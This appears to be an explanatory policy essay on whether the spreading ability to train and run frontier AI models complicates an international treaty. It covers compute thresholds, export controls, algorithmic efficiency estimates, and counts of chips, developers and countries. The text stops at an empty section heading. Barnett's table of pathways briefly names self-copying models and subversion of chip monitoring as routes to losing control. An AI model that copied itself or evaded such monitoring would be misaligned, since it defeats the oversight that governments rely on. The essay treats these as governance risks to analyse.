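# The spread of frontier AI capability to more states and firms as a barrier to international agreement

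## The argument and the terms it uses

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. They train those models on specialised chips, nearly all of which come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Some researchers who want an international agreement to limit advanced AI argue that a deal needs few signatories while few parties can build the models and few firms supply the chips. If the ability to build the models spreads to more states and firms, they argue, a deal will need more signatories, and governments that put off negotiating may wait too long.

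"Ability" here can mean either *frontier capability* or a *fixed capability*. Frontier capability is what the best models can do at a given date, so it rises as models improve. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as a given skill at cyberattack, and researchers can track its price from year to year. The argument about spread mostly concerns fixed capabilities, because many buyers may be able to afford a model a few years after it led the world.

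### Training, running, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. In *training*, the developer finds those numbers by running billions or trillions of examples through the network, while an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Running* a model, or *inference*, means passing a question through the finished network to get an answer.

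*Compute* is the computing work that either job takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. To make this conversion, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak operations per second, at a low numerical precision common in AI work, by the H100's.

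Training a model takes far more chips than running it because the developer has to process all the training examples within a few months, while a running copy handles only the questions it is given. Developers accept the expense of training because they pay it once and can then run as many copies as they like. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025) gives typical figures of tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model and a few dozen to run one copy. A company with millions of customers needs many copies and therefore many chips, but someone who wants a single copy for a harmful purpose needs only a few dozen. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question, but the gap between training a model and running a copy remains very wide.

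Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, making it an *open-weight model*. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it.

### What an agreement might restrict

The simplest rule is for states to forbid any training run above a set amount of compute, called the *compute threshold*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the eight specify a threshold, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

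An agreement could also limit the release of weights, so that a developer could train a model and sell access to it but not publish its weights. Or members could impose export controls, refusing to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips.

Export controls on chips differ from the other measures because they need the consent of the sellers but not of the state denied the chips. A cap on training, for example, works only on those who accept it or can be forced to comply.

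### The argument in five premises

1. A fixed capability gets cheaper to train.
2. So more states and firms can reach dangerous levels.
3. Copies of capable models spread even to those who cannot train them.
4. The *control points* in the chip supply weaken. (A control point is a stage of supply with so few producers that controlling them controls everyone downstream.)
5. More *necessary parties* make an agreement harder to reach and to keep. (A necessary party is a state or firm whose refusal to take part would defeat the agreement's purpose.)

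Therefore waiting makes agreement harder.

The parts of this argument are several years old. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) described an "access effect", in which better chips and methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. They expected this to complicate coordination once that level was dangerous. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argued that existing rules assumed a "Big Compute" world of expensive and conspicuous data centres and would fit badly in a "Proliferation" world of small, hidden and freely copied models.

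Koopmanschap and Barten apply the point to treaties. As the compute needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one, and inspectors have a harder time finding them. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that stands out on satellite images. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. This is the "keep" half of premise 5. It would be a problem even if every state had signed in good faith, because each would still want to know what hardware the others had.

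The premises do not all depend on one another. Published weights would spread a dangerous model even if training never got cheaper. The chip premise matters because the number of necessary parties depends on who controls the supply of chips as well as on what training costs. If a state that wants to build a dangerous model can buy chips only from the agreement's members, they can refuse to sell and leave it outside, so it is not a necessary party. Once it finds another supplier, the members have to win its consent or coerce it.

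The number of states and firms an agreement must include also depends on the source of the danger. If a particular skill is dangerous, such as helping to design a pathogen, each fall in the cost of a model with that skill can add parties. If the danger comes only from the most capable model at any given time, the agreement needs only the few parties that can afford to train at the frontier, and cheaper training of last year's models adds none.

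### Makers, runners and suppliers

The number of actors that have frontier AI can mean the number that can *make* a dangerous model, the number that can *run* one, or the number that *supply the inputs*, mainly chips and the equipment for making them. These counts are easy to confuse, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

In a hypothetical case, five firms can afford to train the most capable AI models. The next generation costs ten times as much, and two firms drop out. One of the remaining three then publishes its model's weights. Only three firms can now train frontier models, but anyone with a few dozen suitable chips can run one, which previously only the original five could do. The number of chip suppliers has not changed. Whether AI has spread depends on which of these groups is counted. Someone negotiating a training cap would say the job had become easier, while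 someone worried about misuse would say it had become hopeless.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that the cost of running models has dropped steeply while the infrastructure for advanced training continues to concentrate. A country that can cheaply run someone else's model does not necessarily know how to train its own. Gomes cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), who sort countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to running, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

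How many parties must agree depends on the kind of rule. A training cap needs agreement among the makers. A limit on releasing weights does too, but once one maker breaks it, the parties that matter are the runners. Export controls need agreement among the suppliers.

### Barnett's "closing window"

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case against waiting. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has published plans for halting the development of more advanced AI. In the paper, he tries to list the events that would leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they all later wanted to.

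Barnett assumes a form of restraint based on a draft agreement that he and three co-authors published in 2025. States would ban training above a compute threshold. They would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and check that nobody uses the chips for a forbidden training run. They would also restrict research that would undercut the threshold, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites. Each state would let the others verify its compliance. People could go on running today's models, which Barnett does not class as catastrophically dangerous. He uses that term for models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified into either kind.

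The regime focuses on training because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one. Barnett estimates 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and a cluster of only a few for running the model, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch very small clusters. Deleting the model would not remove the need for inspection, because nobody has a method for a state to prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many separate chips.

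Barnett then sets out fifteen pathways to losing the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups, and grades each pathway by how easily governments could undo it.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of hardware governance | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
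| Erosion of the training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and gains from running models for longer | Training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing models that can sustain and copy themselves | None | None |
| Loss of political feasibility | None | Social dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence |

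The five pathways that Barnett grades as almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files. Nobody can make people forget a training method or delete every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Chips are physical objects that governments can in principle collect, though Barnett writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation of hardware might also be effectively irreversible.

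These grades are one researcher's judgements. They support the claim that waiting makes agreement harder better than they support the claim that it does so by increasing the number of parties. Barnett discusses the number of parties only briefly, under geopolitical change, where he says that coordination gets harder if AI development becomes more widely distributed, because there are more actors to appease. Most of the other pathways would hinder a treaty even between two states. For example, the United States and China could not verify each other's deletions even if no other country owned any chips.

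Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody can say how much hardware proliferation is too much, predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research on its own. He argues that governments should therefore act early. That seems right if early steps, such as tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated, have as few drawbacks as he thinks. But without a threshold, no government can work out what it would lose by delaying another year.

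### Who disputes the premises

All five premises have critics, and some of the critics are people who accept much of the rest.

Kembery warns that the efficiency gains lowering training costs may reach unknown limits and level off. Gomes notes that prices have fallen more sharply for running existing models than for training new ones.

Pilz and colleagues give the main reply to the claim that more actors will reach dangerous levels of capability. They argue that the improvements that help small developers also help the biggest spenders, who stay ahead and encounter new dangers first. On this view, governments can address the worst risks by overseeing a few firms, "at least for a time".

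There is better evidence for the spread of copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Gomes objects that data centres in most countries lack the chips for training or advanced inference, which makes downloaded models less useful to those countries. However, a single copy needs only a few dozen chips, which a government could easily obtain.

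Critics object most strongly to the chip premise. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to close its gap with Nvidia.

Barnett himself suggests a way to handle the number of parties. A regime could plausibly start with an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would then bring in its allies. Newcomers would then cause serious trouble mainly if they belonged to neither camp.

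## Why a given capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

The computing cost of training a model is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each operation. Better chips lower the price, while better algorithms and training data lower the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Researchers call this second gain *algorithmic efficiency*. The two gains multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as many operations and training needs a third as many, the cost falls to a sixth.

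The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall quickly. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have also become cheaper to train. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

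Better hardware lowers the cost of a given capability more slowly than better algorithms do, but its effect is better measured. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4 times a year. Chips that handle shorter, less precise numbers added a further gain of up to ten times. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary far more, and the first premise depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

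### A billion-dollar run, three years later

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, a little slower than its historical rate. Over three years, the cost of computing falls by a factor of about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). The table combines this with three possible rates of improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain over three years | Combined with hardware | Cost of the same capability |
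|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | about 59 times | about $17 million |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | about 2,200 times | about $460,000 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | about 475,000 times | about $2,000 |

In the first row, the model is still a project for a well-funded company. In the second, a university laboratory could pay for it, and in the third, it costs about as much as a good laptop.

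The laptop example is only a rough illustration, because the rate behind it, a 60-fold fall in training compute per year, is very uncertain. The rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a quick analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages standard tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to see how fast the requirement fell. A weighted average of the slopes is about 60 times a year, and the median is 16. Individual slopes range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and some rest on only two or three models. Scher expected a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

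A 60-fold gain every year for three years would also be unprecedented. The standard historical estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), is a 22,000-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 3 times a year. The last row of the table implies a gain ten times as large in only three years. The calculation covers only the computing for the final training run, and spending on engineers' salaries, failed experiments and data does not fall sixtyfold every year.

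### Catching up and pushing ahead

Some of the gap between 3 and 60 is noise, but the two studies also measured different things. The historical estimate covers *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's test scores also reflect later stages, including training in step-by-step reasoning.

Scher also measured how quickly followers catch up, defined as the time between one developer reaching a capability and another being able to reach it with a tenth of the compute. Unlike the pioneer, followers know the capability is possible, may have learned something about how it was achieved, and can train on text written by stronger models. As a check, Scher compared two Chinese Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one took about a tenth of the compute and did better on the tests.

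Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much more capability the leaders gain from better methods with a given amount of compute. It is hard to observe because the direct test would be to train an old design on a modern budget, and nobody wants to pay for that. Researchers instead train small models and extrapolate. The first premise needs only the catch-up rate, though the frontier rate affects whether the followers ever catch up fully.

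The catch-up rate is less reliable than it looks. Developers tune newer models to the popular tests, which exaggerates the gain. Reasoning models also shift part of the cost from training to use, so a follower that saves money on training may spend some of those savings on running the model.

Anson Ho, who led the historical estimate, reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in 2026. The published figures for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says it might change from day to day. The estimates are uncertain because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. Ho also criticises his earlier model for assuming that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which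 is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting for this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Other recent estimates fall within Ho's range but don't narrow it much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 tests on a common scale and estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Separating the effect of compute from that of better methods required families of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and there was enough data for only three, all from Meta. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, though this mainly reflects the cost of running models.

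The premise does not depend on a precise figure. At 2 times a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, the billion-dollar run would still cost only about $57 million after three years. But because the rate is uncertain, it is unclear when others could afford the run, and whether they would be a few dozen more companies or thousands of laboratories.

### Gains that need a large computer

The table assumes the same rate of improvement for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain, they first replaced improvements in a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding generous estimates from other studies for untested inventions brought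 the total to less than 100-fold.

The researchers then trained models of various sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage thus grew with scale, and when the researchers extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, it reached about 350-fold. A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, also helped mainly in large runs. In total, the researchers accounted for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 scale, with these two changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone with a very small computing budget, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of about 20-fold, less than the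 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware.

These results are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million weights, tiny by current standards. The study also leaves out the reasoning methods that arrived after 2023. But if the pattern holds, it changes who benefits.

Suppose a new method cuts the cost of compute fivefold for small training runs and a hundredfold for the very largest. A firm with $1 million can now train a model that used to cost $5 million, while a firm with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $100 billion. The small firm can train a better model than before, but it is further behind the large firm. A model that used to cost $1 billion might now cost $20 million. Old frontier capabilities therefore still get cheaper when larger runs save more, but the newcomers are more likely to be firms and governments with tens of millions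 of dollars to spend than hobbyists with a few thousand.

Most of the saving in the 3,360 figure comes from comparing today's giant models with versions built on the LSTM design, which firms never built. A government that wants to reproduce a model from 2025 already has the transformer, so it gains from waiting only what people have invented since 2025. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a "mixture of experts", a transformer in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as runs get larger, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times. Steep past gains therefore don't guarantee that training will be any cheaper for next year's followers.

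Better data may help small actors more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, all free to download, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the six years, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 44, or slightly under 2 a year, which is well short of Ho's best guess and roughly what one would expect if small budgets gain less. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has room to absorb poor material.

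Scale cannot be the only explanation either. Ho points out in a review for Epoch AI that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

### Why the leaders' bills go up

Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. The same improvement that lets a follower reach last year's level also lets the leader go beyond this year's on an unchanged budget, which they call the *performance effect*. They illustrate it with a large investor, a middling company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches some "Capability X" first. The company follows and eventually so does the individual, but by then the large investor has gone beyond it.

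The frontier gets more expensive because budgets can grow, and leading developers have a reason to spend their savings on a bigger run as long as more compute buys a more useful model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If hardware gives 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year, the cost of keeping up nearly triples annually. The few known prices show similar growth. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, an increase of about 2.8 times a year.

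By 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing for the final training run is no longer the only large expense. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each spending billions on data, which now includes the simulated tasks on which models practise. A follower can avoid much of this expense by imitation, but a state that wants to lead cannot.

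Pilz and colleagues allow for an exception when a task has a *performance ceiling*, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a rich laboratory gains nothing by spending more on the problem, and everyone else has caught up. If a dangerous skill has such a ceiling, the leaders' advantage in it will fade however much they spend.

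### The acceleration of 2026, and who shares in it

The most recent evidence on pace is OpenAI's own record of *pretraining loss*, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plotted the record's 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster.

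Part of this may be one company catching up after a delay. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without a lasting change in the pace of progress.

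Loss also fails to capture much of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Two broader indexes of capability show no bend in 2026 to match the one in loss, according to a later METR note covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

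Loss can fall because a company ran a larger training job as well as because it found a better method, so the record does not give a new figure for the cost table. It does show a leader improving quickly, but the first premise depends on whether anyone else benefits from that improvement.

Leading companies try to keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now reach outsiders mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and independent discovery. Secrecy has tightened since. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic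 did so because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Even Pachocki hesitated to publish the loss figures, because competitors could use them to see where OpenAI stands.

A company would have little reason to guard methods its rivals already had, so some of the gains evidently stay in-house, at least for a while. But the leading companies were already secretive in the period Scher studied, and followers still cut their compute needs severalfold or more each year. That rate already includes whatever they gained through leaks, rediscovery or imitation. The effect of secrecy is harder to predict if AI systems start to produce new methods inside one laboratory faster than people can take them elsewhere. In that case, last year's models could keep getting cheaper for everyone while the leaders' advantage grows.

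### Absolute danger and relative advantage

The first premise holds only for absolute levels of capability. A capability that is very expensive today will probably be affordable to many more states and firms within a few years, but that does not mean any of them will have caught up with the leaders. For a given agreement, the absolute level may matter far more than the gap with the leaders, or far less.

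A treaty against a particular capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, needs more parties as that capability gets cheaper, and progress at the frontier does little to help. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Cheaper training would also make a compute threshold less effective. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three years will achieve what takes 10²⁸ FLOP now. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep equally capable models out of reach, and each cut would bring smaller firms and poorer states under the rules.

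Two rival powers bargaining over military advantage care about the gap between their own capabilities, much as a stock trader with slightly faster software can take the profit from a slower one. A third country that has just trained a model matching the frontier of two years ago hardly changes that gap. If the cost of training a frontier model keeps nearly tripling each year, fewer parties may be able to change it at all. On this view, the spread of capability is no reason to hurry an agreement.

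But a treaty that capped training would act as a performance ceiling. The leaders would stop at the cap while everyone else's costs kept falling, so the followers would eventually reach the same level. The leaders would still have more chips and could run more copies of their models, but they would have given up their lead in quality. A government that valued that lead would refuse the cap unless the followers were also held back, so an agreement between two powers would have to include countries that had seemed irrelevant to it.

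## Which states and firms a deal would have to bind today

Which states and firms are necessary parties depends on what the agreement forbids and how long it has to last. An outsider is a necessary party if it could do the forbidden thing within that time, if doing so would be enough to ruin the deal, and if the members could not stop it without its consent (by refusing to sell it chips, for example).

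Which states an agreement must bind can depend on which AI capabilities it covers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 fully compromised a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a harder test, on 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, the best closed models took full control of the program about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. Judging by this model alone, an agreement covering AI that can break into a weakly defended network already needed to include China that month, while one covering only AI that can fully exploit a modern browser did not, though it would have been unwise to rely on that lasting.

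### Models, developers and countries

States and firms are easier to count by compute threshold than by skill. Epoch AI has published a list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, with entries up to mid-2025. The breakdown below sorts them by developer and country.

| Training compute | Models | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 12 | 4 |
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 2 | 1 |

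Seven of the twelve developers are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. Three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai), and the others are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The two models above 10²⁶ FLOP are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3. These counts are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not rule out another 22 models. Saudi Arabia is on the list because of one model, which passed the threshold for inclusion by an estimated 10%.

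The number of models above a fixed compute threshold should rise quickly, because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148.

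It is hard to say whether the world has kept to that schedule. A later Epoch AI summary adds one more model above the line, Grok 4, whose training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known run. That brings the number of identified models to at least three, compared with a projected ten. But the leading companies have become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used or how long training took for several of their largest systems.

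The true number is probably higher, given how many chips these companies have. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. At the end of 2025, each of the five largest American developers had access to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents or more, so any of them could have passed that threshold several times since.

Even if the projection of 200 models comes true, a deal would not need 200 parties, because one developer can make several models. OpenAI alone made eight of the 33 models on the list. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, investment stalls and only one or two developers can still pay for the largest training runs, but there would still be 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Counts by country have a different flaw, because a model whose authors work at institutions in several countries can count once for each country, according to Our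 World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*.

An agreement could keep the number of models it covers steady by raising its threshold as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with little change through 2028. But models as capable as today's best would soon drop below the threshold, which would leave dangerous models outside the agreement if today's best are already dangerous.

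### Who has the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total. Computing power is also concentrated by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

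China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on the measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large clusters, puts China's share at 15% and the United States' at 75%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

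The companies that train the best models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
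|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, these five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to jobs such as choosing which advertisements to show. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% between them, but they have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years.

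Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", a category for buyers other than large cloud companies, leading developers and Chinese customers. It leaves out smuggled chips and unsold stock, and it does not record where a company's chips are located. The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated peak speed, which may differ from its speed in use.

The gaps matter because an owner with a small share of the world's chips can still do harm. The five American owners and all Chinese companies together account for about 76% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and everyone else has nearly 5 million. Barnett estimated that training a frontier model took 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so a buyer with half a percent of the world's supply has enough. Most of the 5 million are presumably scattered among many owners, and a typical training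 run needs its chips close together, but it can't be concluded from these percentages that only two countries can train a frontier model.

### The frontier developers and the next tier

The American developers at the frontier are the five in the table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an index of AI capabilities in September 2026 with a score of 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China has more developers, but they have less money. The best known are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and ByteDance, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) counts at least seven that make advanced systems. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

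Many other governments want models of their own. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) tracks 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Most build data centres or buy computing time. Those that produce a model have usually adapted a foreign open-weight one, but by June 2026 there were 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS found that the models from these projects were all far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

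South Korea has one of the largest sovereign AI projects. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the compute. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each word fragment in the data. With 33 billion weights active at a time and 10 trillion fragments, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold and a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

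In Europe, Mistral trained a model with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and Switzerland has trained a smaller one, Apertus. In India, Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans to build data centres, models and applications, according to the same paper. The United Arab Emirates leads a regional ranking, and *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, credits the country's Falcon models for that lead. The newsletter writer consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries with projects that aim to reach the frontier with models built from scratch.

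Some states have large AI budgets but less to show for them. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed spending in the CNAS index, though the total mixes announced plans with money already spent. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. At the same 40% of peak speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month but would need most of a year for 10²⁶.

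Oracle, an American company, also operates the cloud that Abu Dhabi's chips are part of. A state has some power over chips on its soil, since it controls the land and electricity and could seize the buildings as a last resort. But hosting chips does not give it researchers who know how to train a frontier model, or free it from its suppliers. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects CNAS tracks, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine one outside China that needs no American technology.

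An agreement that capped training near today's frontier would need the United States and China, but no one in the next tier yet. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, France would be a candidate, with South Korea and the Gulf states close behind. The United States could refuse them new chips, but they might already have enough for a run of that size. Refusing chips to allies could also backfire. Woodward and Rogoyski note that America's ability to switch off GPS in a crisis was enough to make Europe pay for its own satellite navigation system.

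### When a firm counts as a party

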